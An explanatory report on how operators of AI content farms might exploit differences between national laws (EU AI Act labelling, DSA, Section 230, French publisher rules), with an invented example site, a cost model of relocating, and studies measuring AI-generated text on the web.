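# Regulatory arbitrage in hosting AI-generated content and its effects on the information commons

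## How a site can sit under one country's law and be read in another

Regulatory arbitrage means locating an activity where the rules are laxer while still serving customers where the rules are stricter. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces the term to debates about offshore finance in the era of deregulation and complains that some writers now use it for every kind of legal avoidance. Apple is a well-known example from outside AI. It put billions in profits into subsidiaries that exploited differences between American and Irish tax law and, when Irish officials cracked down, moved the arrangement to Jersey (Pollman, 2019, *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*), while its customers stayed where they were.

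On the web, a person can write in one country, store the pages in a second and find readers through a search engine in a third, where the law on that content may be stricter. A jurisdiction is permissive for a given kind of content if its law or its enforcement does not restrict that content, though it may be strict about something else. In 1993 a Canadian judge banned publication of anything about the trial of Karla Homolka, to avoid prejudicing the later trial of her former husband. American news programmes covered it, so the United States was the permissive jurisdiction for reporting on the trial. Yet Canada's Copyright Act guaranteed authors the right to write under a pseudonym, as Froomkin (1996) noted in *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage*, an early account of the problem.

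A flood of poor pages might damage the information commons, the stock of public information that anyone can read, search and reuse. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, treated information as a common-pool resource, the economists' term for something that many people use and that is hard to keep anyone from using. Wikipedia is the clearest example, since volunteers write it and anyone may copy it. The article *Digital commons* defines the commons more strictly, requiring people to share the resource in ways that let everyone build on it. Search results fit that definition only loosely, because one company owns the index, but many readers use them to reach everything else. Reading a page does not use it up, but people have limited time and attention for finding good pages and checking them, and *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) warns that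 synthetic content may make material in the commons harder to find.

### From prompt to reader

In an invented example, a man runs an AI content farm, a site that publishes large volumes of mostly machine-written text with little human oversight, usually for advertising money or influence. He lives in a country that has no rule on labelling machine-written news and does little about false statements online. The readers he wants live in a richer country that regulates both. He calls the site the Lakeside Bulletin and fills it with local news and health advice.

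A site operator prompts a language model for forty articles and posts them for readers in another country without reading most of them. The police and courts of his own country can reach him directly. The readers' country usually has to ask them for help, and Froomkin pointed out that many legal systems will not allow a prosecution unless the act is an offence in both places. If the operator's country has no such offence, the request fails.

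The company that holds the site's contracts and bank account answers to the law of the country where it is incorporated, which may be a third country with low taxes. A regulator who wins a fine against the company may find that it has few or no assets. Courts in the country of the domain registrar, which sells the operator the site's name, can order the registrar to suspend the name or disclose who bought it. Courts can also issue orders to the registry, which runs an entire ending such as .de or .com, if it is in their country.

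The host rents out the computer that stores the pages. That computer is subject to the law of the country where it stands and to the law of the host's home country. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) cites the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from US providers, as an example of one country's law applying to servers in another.

A content delivery network, or CDN, usually sits between the host and the reader and keeps copies of pages on servers near the people who read them. The reader's browser connects only to the CDN. The largest CDN, Cloudflare, is an American company under American law, though any country where it does business also has some power over it. Han, Kumar and Durumeric (2022), in *On the Infrastructure Providers That Support Misinformation Websites*, crawled 440 misinformation and hate sites in 2021 and found that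 Cloudflare served 34.3% of them, compared with 19.6% of a sample of mainstream sites.

An advertising network places advertisements on the page and pays the operator a share of the revenue. It sells space to advertisers in the readers' country and often keeps an office there, which lets that country fine it. Mainstream networks also deal with dubious sites. Google served advertisements to 69% of the misinformation sites that carried any, according to *Before & After* (2024), a study of the European Union's code of practice on disinformation.

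The search engine stores a copy of the site in its index and shows it to people searching for related subjects. If the company does business in the readers' country, a court there can order it to delist a page, which removes the page from the results but leaves it online. The reader is entirely subject to the strict country's law, but few laws punish reading. The state's remaining option is to make internet providers block the site.

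The strict country therefore has the least power over the man who typed the prompt and more over the companies that bring him readers and money. Those companies did not write the articles, and countries disagree about how far to hold them responsible. Pathak (2026), in *Private Law Challenges of AI-Generated Content in Cross-Border Digital Markets*, describes a hypothetical deepfake that defames a French citizen. An Indian user makes it with a system trained on American data, and a Chinese platform hosts it. Pathak argues that at present no country's law governs the liability. That seems too strong for a chain like the Bulletin's, where several countries have a claim on some link. The victim lacks a country that is both willing to act and able to reach the person responsible.

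### How a search engine finds the page

Google describes its search engine as working in three stages, starting with crawling. Because no central registry lists the pages on the web, Google finds them by following links from pages it already knows and by reading sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners submit. Its crawler then requests each page at its address, much as a browser would, and runs any scripts on it. In every country, the machine that answers at that address supplies the page, and for the Bulletin that machine belongs to the CDN.

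The second stage is indexing. Google groups pages with similar content, picks the most representative page from each group and may store it in the index, along with signals such as its language, the country its content is local to and how usable the page is. Google doesn't guarantee that it will index any page, and low quality is a common reason for leaving one out. The third stage is ranking, which happens when someone enters a query. The search engine finds matching pages in the index and orders them by hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location, language and device.

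The geography that matters here is that of the intended audience. Google's *Managing multi-regional and multilingual sites* lists server location as one hint about that audience, but "not a definitive signal", because many sites use CDNs or rent better equipment abroad. A national domain ending such as .de is a stronger signal, although Google treats some national endings, including .ai, .io and .me, as belonging to no particular country. Local addresses, phone numbers and currency on the page also count, as do links from other local sites. The Bulletin's operator can supply nearly all of these signals from anywhere.

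If the owner later moves the site to a server on another continent, little will probably change. Search Engine Roundtable's *Moving Your Server To A New Country Generally Won't Set The Geotarget* (2018) reported that, according to John Mueller of Google, such a move does not usually change which country Google treats as the site's target.

*Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Google rule against search spam as a ban on producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. The rule depends on the purpose of the pages, so a careful machine-written site can comply even if it is hosted in a permissive country, and a content farm can break the rule even if it is hosted in a strict one.

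### What language models changed

Before language models, the operator of a content farm could either pay a person to write each page or copy other people's pages, in which case a search engine might group the copy with the original and show only the original. A language model writes a fluent, plausible page in new words for very little money.

If a page costs *c* to make and a thousand views bring in *r* from advertising, the page pays for itself after 1000*c*/*r* views. In an invented example where a thousand views earn $2, an article that costs $30 needs 15,000 views to break even, while a page that costs one cent needs five. At one cent a page, the operator no longer has to guess which subjects will be popular, because he can publish thousands of pages that hardly anyone opens and still profit from the few that catch on.

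The model also writes in the readers' language, so the Bulletin doesn't need human writers who know it. This may matter more for the cross-border question than the price does, because an operator who wanted readers in a foreign country once needed such writers, and many of them lived there, under its law.

Checking content has not become easier in the way that producing it has. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) argues that low-grade generated material in software is "cheap to generate but expensive to review", so its makers gain while the burden falls on shared resources. Its example is the open-source project curl, which in January 2026 stopped rewarding people who report security flaws because plausible but unfounded machine-written reports were taking up reviewers' time. Most web pages have no reviewer, but a Wikipedia editor who has to decide whether the Lakeside Bulletin is a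 real newspaper is in much the same position as curl's volunteers.

### When a foreign site counts as arbitrage

Pages cross borders all the time, and most of the traffic has nothing to do with the law. A site is a case of regulatory arbitrage when four conditions hold together:

1. **Difference.** The rules on the content differ between the two places.
2. **Motive.** The operator chose its place because of that difference.
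3. **Reach.** The content still reaches people in the stricter place.
4. **Enforcement.** The stricter place cannot cheaply enforce its rule.

Motive is the hardest condition to establish, but it should stay because the definitions that Pollman collects all include it. Each involves designing an activity to obtain a particular legal treatment. Difference is the condition that governments can remove by agreeing on common rules, though Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects rival national interests to get in the way. Enforcement depends on the whole chain, so if the readers' country can cut off the Bulletin's income with one letter to an advertising network, the operator's address protects him very little.

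The Homolka trial shows that some of the conditions can hold without the others. Within days of the judge's publication ban, Canadians had set up an online newsgroup that carried foreign press reports. A mailing list called Teale Tales then sent details of the trials to Canadian subscribers through a Finnish remailer, a service that strips the sender's identity from e-mail. The rules differed, the reports reached Canadians, and enforcement was weak. The authorities prosecuted people who handed out photocopies of foreign articles but apparently nobody who distributed the same material electronically. The use of the Finnish service looks like an attempt to get round the ban. The list later moved to a computer in the United States. Froomkin attributes this move to traffic, though it could be mistaken for an attempt to gain the protection of American free-speech law. At its peak the list made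 up 90% of everything passing through the remailer and threatened to overwhelm it.

A foreign operator, then, does not by itself prove regulatory arbitrage, because people mostly work where they live. The Bulletin's owner might well have run the same site from the same flat under the strictest press law in the world. The low cost of living there makes modest advertising income worth having, which explains the business as well as lax rules do. Pollman argues that companies, too, can rarely choose a country's law separately from its workers, its investors and its appeal to executives as a place to live, which is one reason they exploit legal differences less often than they could.

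Foreign hosting is even weaker evidence of arbitrage because it is so common. *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (Habib, Ruth and colleagues, 2025) examined which companies served the 10,000 most popular sites in each of 150 countries. American providers had the largest share in all but five countries, and in African countries local providers served 3% of the sites on average. Suppose that ordinary sites run from those African countries use foreign hosts as often as the popular sites do, 97% of the time. Then even if every arbitrageur hosts abroad, finding a foreign host multiplies the odds of arbitrage by the ratio of the two rates, 1/0.97, or about 1.03. The 97% figure is a rough assumption, since people in those countries also visit many sites run from elsewhere, but the true figure would have to be far lower for a foreign host to be useful evidence.

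The timing of a move is better evidence that a company chose a country for its laws. Apple moved its tax arrangement to Jersey after Ireland cracked down on such schemes. Shortly before the EU's data protection regulation took effect, Facebook shifted the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office to its American headquarters, where privacy law was looser. A content farm that changed country in the month a labelling law came into force would suggest the same motive.

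Anonymity can look like arbitrage but often is not. Suppose the Bulletin's owner lives in the strict country, near his readers. He buys the domain through a service that keeps his name off the public record and puts a CDN in front of the host. He is now about as hard to sue as a man overseas, but he has moved nothing and gained nothing from any difference between two countries' laws. The CDN also misleads researchers. Both Han and colleagues and Habib and colleagues could often see only the company that delivers a page to the reader, so a site that seems to be hosted in the United States may keep its files anywhere.

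Froomkin distinguished traceable anonymity, where some intermediary could reveal the person, from untraceable anonymity. A name that a registrar holds in confidence is traceable if a court can reach the registrar, so the registrar's location matters. Froomkin gave the example of a sender who routes messages through remailers in several countries, so that anyone trying to identify the sender has to hire lawyers in each.

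### Kinds of evidence

Legal texts can show that rules differ, but not whether anyone has moved because of it. Crawls of the web and of search results estimate how much generated text is online, usually with a detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) cautions that such a measure is not the same as actual authorship. Crawls also seldom identify a site's operator, so they rarely reveal motive.

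Journalists can name the people involved, as Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) did for a group of bought-up news sites in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*. But reporters choose striking cases, so even a large number of their stories can't show how common the practice is. Audience figures measure reach, which matters because a content farm that nobody visits has no effect even if it evades a rule. Court files are useful for studying enforcement and its cost, but they cover only disputes that someone could afford to bring. Records from before and after a new law or a change in a search engine's policy come closest to testing motive, as long as nothing else changed in the same weeks. Experiments with labels, watermarks and filtered training text instead test how well the proposed remedies would work.

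## The rules that differ and the reasons to move

The owner of the Lakeside Bulletin gains from changing countries only if the move frees him from some legal duty, so the search for a motive starts with the laws. Simple arithmetic can then show who would profit from the differences between those laws, but not who has used them. The table lists the duties that an AI content farm might hope to escape, with dates as of December 2026.

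| Rule | Who carries the duty | What it requires | Applies from | Claimed reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | The person or company that uses the AI system professionally, here the site's operator | A label on machine-written text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 | Operators anywhere who foresee readers in the EU |
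| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | The supplier of the AI system | A machine-readable mark in generated text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Suppliers anywhere that sell in the EU or whose output people use there |
| China's labelling measures | Services that generate or distribute content online | Visible and hidden labels, on text as well as images and sound | 1 September 2025 | Foreign firms that serve the Chinese market |
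| California's AI Transparency Act | Makers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users | Marks in images, video and audio, but not text | 2 August 2026 | Systems open to people in California |
| French legal-notice rule | The site's publisher | The names of the publisher, the director of publication and the host, on the site | 2004 | Uncertain outside the EU; sites elsewhere in the EU answer mainly to their home state |
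| EU Digital Services Act | Hosts and platforms, with extra duties for the largest platforms and search engines | Removal of illegal content once the company knows of it | 17 February 2024, earlier for the largest | Services on offer to people in the EU |
| US Section 230 | Nobody; it shields hosts and search engines | Nothing; they are not liable as publishers for what others write | 1996 | American courts |

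Article 50(4) and the French notice rule apply most directly to the man who runs the site. The other duties fall mainly on the companies that supply his text or carry it to readers, and those companies don't move when he does.

### Labels on machine-written text

Under the AI Act, a deployer is a person or company that uses an AI system professionally. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, someone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional, while someone who shares a deepfake on social media in a personal capacity does not. The Bulletin's owner earns his living from advertising, so he is a deployer.

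A deployer who publishes generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret that phrase broadly, to include topics from elections to consumer safety. Their examples include a newspaper site's AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, and a lifestyle site's comparison of diets for people with a particular disease. The Bulletin's local news and health advice would both qualify, but fantasy novels and ordinary product descriptions would not.

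The operator can leave the label off if the text has had human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission requires the reviewer to know the subject and at least check the facts, so a spell-check is not enough. If the operator then runs the approved article through a model again and this changes its substance, the exception no longer applies.

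Suppose, with invented figures, that a competent checker costs €5 an article and writing one costs one cent. A farm that publishes a thousand articles a month would pay €5,000 for checking and €10 for writing. Labelling is a cheaper way to comply because adding a line to a page costs almost nothing. Its main cost is the revenue lost when the label drives away readers and advertisers.

The exception also requires a publisher that readers can identify. The European Commission expects the responsible person or company to give a name and contact details somewhere easy to find, such as the site's legal information. A content farm that hides its owner would therefore have to label its text even if somebody checked every article.

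The Act applies to deployers outside the EU when people use the output inside it. The Commission limits this to deployers who themselves foresee an audience there, for instance because they direct or authorise distribution in the EU. The duty does not bind deployers whose text reaches the EU through channels they could neither foresee nor control. The Bulletin is an easy case if its readers' country is in the EU, because the owner writes about their towns. A content farm in Asia that writes in English for Americans is a harder case, because some Irish people will read it. One of the Commission's examples of foreseeable use is posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet. If courts applied that test to text, it would cover nearly every website.

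Courts may not go that far, since the guidelines do not bind them. When it approved the draft on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) noted that the guidelines would apply only after they are formally adopted in all languages.

This year's amendment of the Act did not change the start date of the operator's duty. The Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules on high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The amended article, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, still contains the labelling duty for text and the editorial exception. The change concerned suppliers. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that those with systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output.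 The operator's duty depends on the date of publication, so an article generated in July needs a label if he published it in August, but not if it was already online.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out in August how it would mark Claude's text. This kind of mark comes with the model, so an operator who moves abroad but keeps the same model does not escape it. The operator would have to change models or remove the mark, and could do either without moving.

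China also places much of the responsibility on companies between the writer and the reader. Four government agencies issued its labelling measures on 14 March 2025, and generation services must label text as well as other material, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025). The rules also cover firms that distribute content online, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). By the time enforcement began that September, developers such as DeepSeek and platforms such as Douyin had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). Foreign firms that serve the Chinese market must also comply, according to PPC Land's *China implements mandatory AI content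 labeling standards effective September*. A content farm abroad that wants readers on a Chinese platform therefore faces these rules, whatever the law of its own country.

American states have mostly passed laws on particular harms, such as deepfakes in election campaigns. California's act is broader, and a 2025 amendment moved its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's duties began. But it binds the makers of large AI systems and does not cover text, so it does not apply to the publisher of a machine-written news site. A content farm in California with only American readers can publish unlabelled health advice that one in Spain would have to label or check.

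### Hosts and search engines

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a host is not liable for a customer's illegal content if it doesn't know the content is illegal, or if it removes the content promptly after finding out. Lafon, Evren and Robert (2026), three French senators who reported in July on the regulation of online information, point out that courts had already tied hosts' liability to knowledge before the Act. They also note that the word "disinformation" appears in the Act's preamble but in none of its articles. A host does not have to remove a false story that breaks no other law.

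The law is less clear about an article without its label. The European Commission says that a host that only carries generated content is not a deployer and has no liability under the AI Act, though the Commission encourages hosts to preserve marks and labels. The DSA defines illegal content broadly enough that a lawyer could argue it includes an unlabelled article. But the host would struggle to judge a complaint because it cannot see whether a person checked the text before publication.

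In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a host or search engine as the publisher of what somebody else wrote, even if it knows about the content. If a French reader tells an American host about a defamatory article on the Bulletin, the host takes on no new liability under US law, whereas a German host that receives the same letter must act promptly or risk liability. The protection has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, and it does not cover the author.

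The operator might therefore prefer an American host, but the host's size matters more than where it is based. The DSA covers companies anywhere that offer their services in the EU. Those without an office there must appoint a representative in the EU, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, according to King & Spalding's *The Global Content Regulation Landscape* (2025). A large American cloud company with European customers therefore risks a large fine, while a small host with no business in Europe can ignore a letter from the French authorities.

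The DSA sorts online intermediaries into companies that only transmit data, companies that cache it temporarily and companies that host it. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) show in *Between search and platform* that the Act puts search engines in none of these groups, and that scholars disagree about where they belong. They argue that search engines should count as hosts.

Whether Google counts as a host or a cache matters for a farm in a permissive country. As a host, Google could become liable if it kept a result after a reader gave it adequate notice that the page was illegal. As a cache, it would have to act only on learning that the original had gone or that a court or authority had ordered its removal. The Bulletin's original stays online because nobody in its own country objects to it, so under the caching rule an ordinary reader's complaint would not oblige Google to act.

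A search engine has less protection when it writes the answer itself. In May 2026, after two German publishers complained, a Munich court held Google responsible for misleading AI Overviews, the generated answers it places above its search results. According to Lafon and colleagues, the court reasoned that an overview rewrites material in Google's own words, so the limited liability for search results does not cover it. If other courts follow this ruling, Google would have a reason to be careful about repeating the Bulletin's claims to Germans, wherever the Bulletin's owner lives.

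### Finding the publisher

Since 2004 French law has required a commercial site to name its publisher, its director of publication and its host, and breaking the rule is an offence. An amateur may give the public only the host's details, provided the host knows who he is. The names matter because French press law holds the director of publication (if at fault), the author and the producer responsible. A foreign operator can leave the notice off, and anyone who wants to hold him responsible must first find him.

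The Sénat's *Les zones grises de l'information* (2026), a summary of the senators' report, describes identifying offenders as a major obstacle, especially when the platform is foreign. Part of the problem is French procedure. A law of March 2022 bars investigators from demanding connection data, such as an IP address, unless the offence carries at least three years in prison, or one year if it was committed over a network and the data serve only to identify the offender.

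Ordinary defamation and insult carry no prison term, so they fall below the threshold. Lafon and colleagues say these are by far the most numerous press offences. Investigators can still ask for the name and e-mail address a user gave when opening an account, but the user may have made them up.

The other obstacle is getting help from foreign authorities. French judges asked American and Irish authorities to help identify people who had posted defamatory or insulting remarks on social networks headquartered in Ireland. The Americans refused because of the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Irish because defamation is not a crime in Ireland. The senators argue that Ireland may require the act to be an offence in both countries only when a request involves coercion, and that these requests did not.

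French law requires hosts to keep data that identify their users. The penalty for failing to do so is a year in prison and a fine of €250,000, but the senators say the requirement too often has no effect in practice.

They recommend lowering the French threshold, prioritizing legal cooperation with Ireland and creating a court request with a fixed deadline for handing over a user's identity. An EU regulation on electronic evidence, in effect since August 2026, has already removed any minimum-penalty requirement for obtaining connection data that investigators need only to identify someone.

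These findings all concern people with social-media accounts. A website owner may be easier to find because he leaves other traces, such as a domain registration and an advertising account that pays into a bank. The findings still matter for the Bulletin because they show that a writer can be hard to identify from Paris even when he lives there.

### The United States as the permissive country

The United States is the lax jurisdiction for several of these duties. The First Amendment protects much false speech that is neither fraud nor defamation, and gives considerable protection to anonymous publishing. Section 230 protects hosts, and the labelling laws mostly do not cover text. King & Spalding report that in May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreign officials it accused of censoring Americans.

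American law is much stricter about copying. A court can award up to $150,000 for each registered work that someone wilfully copies, and Section 230 does not protect hosts from copyright claims. A content farm that closely rewrites other papers' stories would run a serious risk in the United States.

Other countries combine labelling rules and speech restrictions in different ways. The United Arab Emirates restricts what anyone may publish on religion, politics and national security. Singapore's government can order corrections of statements it considers false, including on foreign platforms with users in the country. A political news farm that moved to either place to avoid a labelling rule could end up with less freedom than before. Ireland, an EU member, has strict labelling rules but is lax on criminal defamation.

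American companies already host so many of the world's sites that it is harder to tell whether a publisher chose an American host for legal reasons. Pathak argues that the differences between European, American, Chinese and Indian law make arbitrage easier, and proposes tying liability to demonstrable control instead of territory.

### Can a country's law reach a foreign site?

In *Law and Borders* (1996), David Johnson and David Post argued that territorial law fits the internet badly. They gave four reasons why law normally stops at a border. A state has physical power over the people inside it, most effects of an act are felt nearby, the people under a law have some say in making it, and anyone who crosses a border knows that the rules may change.

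Each of these weakens online. A page has effects everywhere at once, and its author has no vote in most of the countries where people read it. If every country applied its own law to the page, the author would have to obey all those laws.

Johnson and Post could cite the recent case of CompuServe, an American online service. After Bavarian prosecutors objected to sexual material in certain newsgroups, the company blocked those newsgroups for subscribers worldwide because it had no ready way to block them only for German subscribers. Johnson and Post proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place where users and system operators would make the rules.

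Jack Goldsmith replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998) that people had traded and libelled one another across borders long before the internet, and that courts had worked out ways of choosing which law applied. He also distinguished a state's claim to regulate an act from its power to enforce that claim. A country may declare its law binding on a foreign publisher, but it can usually punish only people with a presence or property on its territory, so most publishers need not fear most countries' laws.

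A state can still act on people and things within its reach, such as local readers and their equipment, internet providers and banks. This makes foreign material harder to get, and Goldsmith thought that was enough. Like any other law, a regulation can work even if some people evade it.

Post answered in 2002 that scale changes the problem, because conflicts between national laws were manageable when cross-border acts were the exception, but on the internet such acts are the norm.

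Content farms support part of each side's argument. The Bulletin's owner can hardly claim he had no notice, since he chose which country's readers to target and writes about its towns. The Commission's test of foreseeable readers therefore addresses much of the unfairness that Johnson and Post saw. But Article 50 has the weakness Goldsmith described, because it claims wide reach with little power to enforce it against an operator who has no assets in Europe. Goldsmith's remedy was to act through intermediaries, as the Chinese measures do. The AI Act does this only in part, because it places duties on the suppliers of models but exempts hosts.

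In a 1997 book chapter on the internet and regulatory arbitrage, Froomkin accepts that states can put pressure on local people and companies but doubts that they can do so cheaply. He also allows that users may move to a stricter regime if it suits them better.

A site might stay under strict rules in the hope of benefits that laxer countries can't offer, as a French case shows. In November 2025 the commission that registers press publications gave six months' recognition to Varactu.fr, a local news site that critics suspected of relying heavily on AI. Registration can give a site access to France's favourable regime for the press. Lafon and colleagues report that the commission refused to renew the recognition in May 2026, citing the use of generative AI to write the articles and doubts about whether the site was a professional operation. The site had maintained that it used AI only to improve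 its formatting.

The EU deals with overlapping laws through the country-of-origin principle. A company that offers an online service answers mainly to the member state where it is established, and the others accept that state's supervision. This spares the company from obeying 27 sets of rules but also lets it choose its supervisor. A country-of-destination rule would instead let the state where the audience lives supervise the company.

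The senators want destination rules on video platforms such as YouTube for the duty to give prominence to public-interest media and, according to the Sénat's summary, for the regulation of advertising that competes with television channels. They do not propose the same for written news sites. A destination rule would settle only who has the right to act, so France would still need a way to collect a fine from someone in another country.

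Lancieri and his co-authors argue that governments set AI, privacy and copyright rules strategically, partly to help their own industries. Some companies respond by exploiting the differences between countries, and others by trying to capture the regulators. Governments must then accept the result or change the rules, which means choosing between strict national laws that leave companies facing a patchwork and looser arrangements that let companies pick the country whose rules suit them.

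The paper suggests that this may lead groups of like-minded countries to push for common rules. It draws on the history of competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing, where the companies were large enough to influence governments. One person with a laptop and an advertising account has no such influence and can only decide whether moving is worth the cost.

### The operator's sum

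A host that stays in its home country expects penalties to cost it *qF*, where *q* is the chance of a penalty and *F* is the size of the penalty. If it moves abroad, the chance falls to *q*′, so it expects to pay *q*′*F* in penalties plus *M*, the cost of moving. Moving saves money when (*q* − *q*′)*F* is greater than *M*.

In a hypothetical case, a site operator faces a 20% chance of a €200,000 penalty at home and a 1% chance abroad, and moving costs €5,000. Moving cuts the expected penalty from €40,000 to €2,000, so after the cost of the move the operator is €33,000 better off on average.

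The figure for *F* is too high for most content farms under the AI Act. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the European Commission says that for small and medium-sized businesses it is whichever is lower. A farm would need a turnover of about €6.7 million before a fine could reach €200,000.

A farm with a turnover of €400,000 could be fined at most €12,000. Moving would save 19% of that, or €2,280, but would cost €5,000, so the operator stays. On these chances, moving to escape the labelling duty starts to save money at a turnover of roughly €880,000. The cap applies to each fine, so repeated fines on the same farm would lower that figure. Other laws can also add to *F*, and damages for defamation have no such cap.

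The chance of a penalty at home may also be lower than 20%. If investigators rarely manage to identify anonymous authors, as the French senators found for social networks, *q* might be 3%. Even with a penalty of €200,000, the move would then save only €4,000. An operator who can hide well enough at home has little reason to leave, so weaker enforcement in the strict country should lead to less arbitrage.

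€5,000 might pay for a company abroad and some paperwork, but not for the owner to move there. If he stays in France, the police can still reach him, and he remains personally liable for any offence that carries a prison sentence. For someone who has always lived in the permissive country, *M* is zero because they never had to decide whether to move.

He can also obey the law by labelling his content. Suppose a label would drive away readers worth €4,000 a year. With the first set of figures, over one year, labelling costs €4,000, moving costs a total of €7,000 and ignoring the law at home costs €40,000, so he labels and stays. He would move only if labelling cost him more than €7,000. For the farm with a turnover of €400,000, ignoring the law at home costs an expected €2,400, less than labelling or moving, so he will most likely carry on as before despite Article 50.

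Penalties from search engines and advertising networks, by contrast, depend little on where a site is hosted. Suppose that readers from Google are worth €100,000 a year to him and that each year there is a 30% chance that Google will drop the site for spam. His expected loss is €30,000 a year whether he hosts at home or abroad, because Google applies its rules to the page and pays little attention to the server's address. This raises his expected bill to €70,000 at home and €37,000 abroad, including the cost of moving, so the difference is still €33,000. The threat of losing search traffic has no effect on where he puts the site, though it may well determine whether the site is worth running. Losing an advertising account also costs him the same in either place, unless the network treats publishers in some countries more harshly.

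This calculation suggests looking for evidence of a legal motive among the operators with the most to gain from moving. These are farms with large revenues and a known owner, and sites funded by a political sponsor, which can absorb the loss of advertising and have more to fear from the courts. A small farm that depends on advertising has little to gain from a move.

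## Measurements of web crawls and search results

The operators with the most to gain from moving abroad run large content farms, so it matters how much generated text is on the web, how many sites consist mainly of it and whether readers come across them. Two studies from 2026 give the fullest answers. Both take their pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that a non-profit builds by crawling the web about once a month, and both rely on detectors, which often misjudge a single page. To deal with this, one team estimated its detectors' error rates and corrected the total, while the other checked fifteen pages from each site before judging it.

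### A quarter of pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* covers 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. A simple random sample would have contained very few pages from the best-connected sites, so the researchers sorted the domains in each crawl into six tiers by PageRank, a score that goes up when other domains link to a site, and goes up more when those domains are themselves well linked. They took every domain in the top tier (about 900) and a random selection from the others, then drew pages at random from each selected domain. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excluded menus and login screens, and weighted the results to match the archive.

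By one estimate, about 24% of the pages studied contained text that a language model had written or edited in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 27.5% in the least-linked tier of pages and 11.6% in the most-linked. The two least-linked tiers hold about 70% of the pages and accounted for 79% of the growth since the end of 2021.

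Many sites in those lower tiers do not resemble content farms. The study's examples include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. If the dog walkers used a chatbot to tidy up their price page, it would count towards the 24% just as an invented health story on the Lakeside Bulletin would. Generated text was most common on commercial sites, with a share of 29.5% for .com addresses, 14.6% for .org and about 6% for .edu and .gov.

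Every detector makes two kinds of mistake: it flags some text that a person wrote and misses some that a model wrote. Let *p* be the share of pages that are generated, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *e* the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. The share it flags altogether is

*f* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

The team estimated *e* by running its detectors on 30 crawls from before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web, so nearly every flag was a mistake. Its main detector, an open version of the commercial product Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those crawls. The team estimated *s* on collections of text known to be generated, where the main detector caught about 72% of the fully generated English text. If it flagged a hypothetical 25% of English pages today,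 the formula would give (25 − 4.5)/(72 − 4.5), or about 30%, so the raw count would be too low. The team's actual, more elaborate model treats pages of different languages, lengths, domain endings and tiers separately, adds a second detector for pages containing English, and allows for uncertainty in the error rates.

In languages other than English, the main detector caught only 36% of the generated text, and the test collections contained no French, Spanish or Japanese. When the catch rate is that low, the estimated share of generated pages depends heavily on its exact value. If a detector flags 7% of pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, a catch rate of 36% implies that 17% of pages are generated, while a catch rate of 50% implies 12%. The estimate for pages with no English was 17.0%, against 32.8% for English-only pages. Varying the assumptions moved the non-English estimate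 between 13.3% and 18.4% but hardly changed the English one.

The published range for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, is narrower than the real uncertainty because it depends on the assumption that the detectors' accuracy shifted once after 2021 and then held steady. Assuming no shift gives an estimate of 27.7% but fits the data much worse. A small pilot that let accuracy drift from crawl to crawl gave figures between 9% and 22%. A rise in flagged pages can mean more generated pages or more human pages flagged by mistake, which might happen if people began to write like chatbots. Every recent crawl contains generated text, so the two causes can't be distinguished from the pages alone.

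### Judging a whole site

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counts sites whose informational text is mostly generated. Counting pages instead would not separate a dog walker's website from a content farm.

Identifying sites that are mostly AI-generated requires a detector with a very low false-positive rate. If 50 of every 1,000 sites are mostly generated, a detector that finds all 50 but wrongly flags 1% of the other 950 will also flag nine or ten human sites, so about one in six flagged sites is a mistake.

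Their system, also called DeGenTWeb, first discards pages that would confuse a detector. It drops pages in other languages, pages shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), pages with little continuous prose and pages that mostly repeat text from elsewhere on the site. It then runs a detector called Binoculars on the remaining pages. Binoculars uses a pair of language models to measure how predictable a text is. Predictable text gets a low score, which suggests machine writing because generated text tends to be more predictable.

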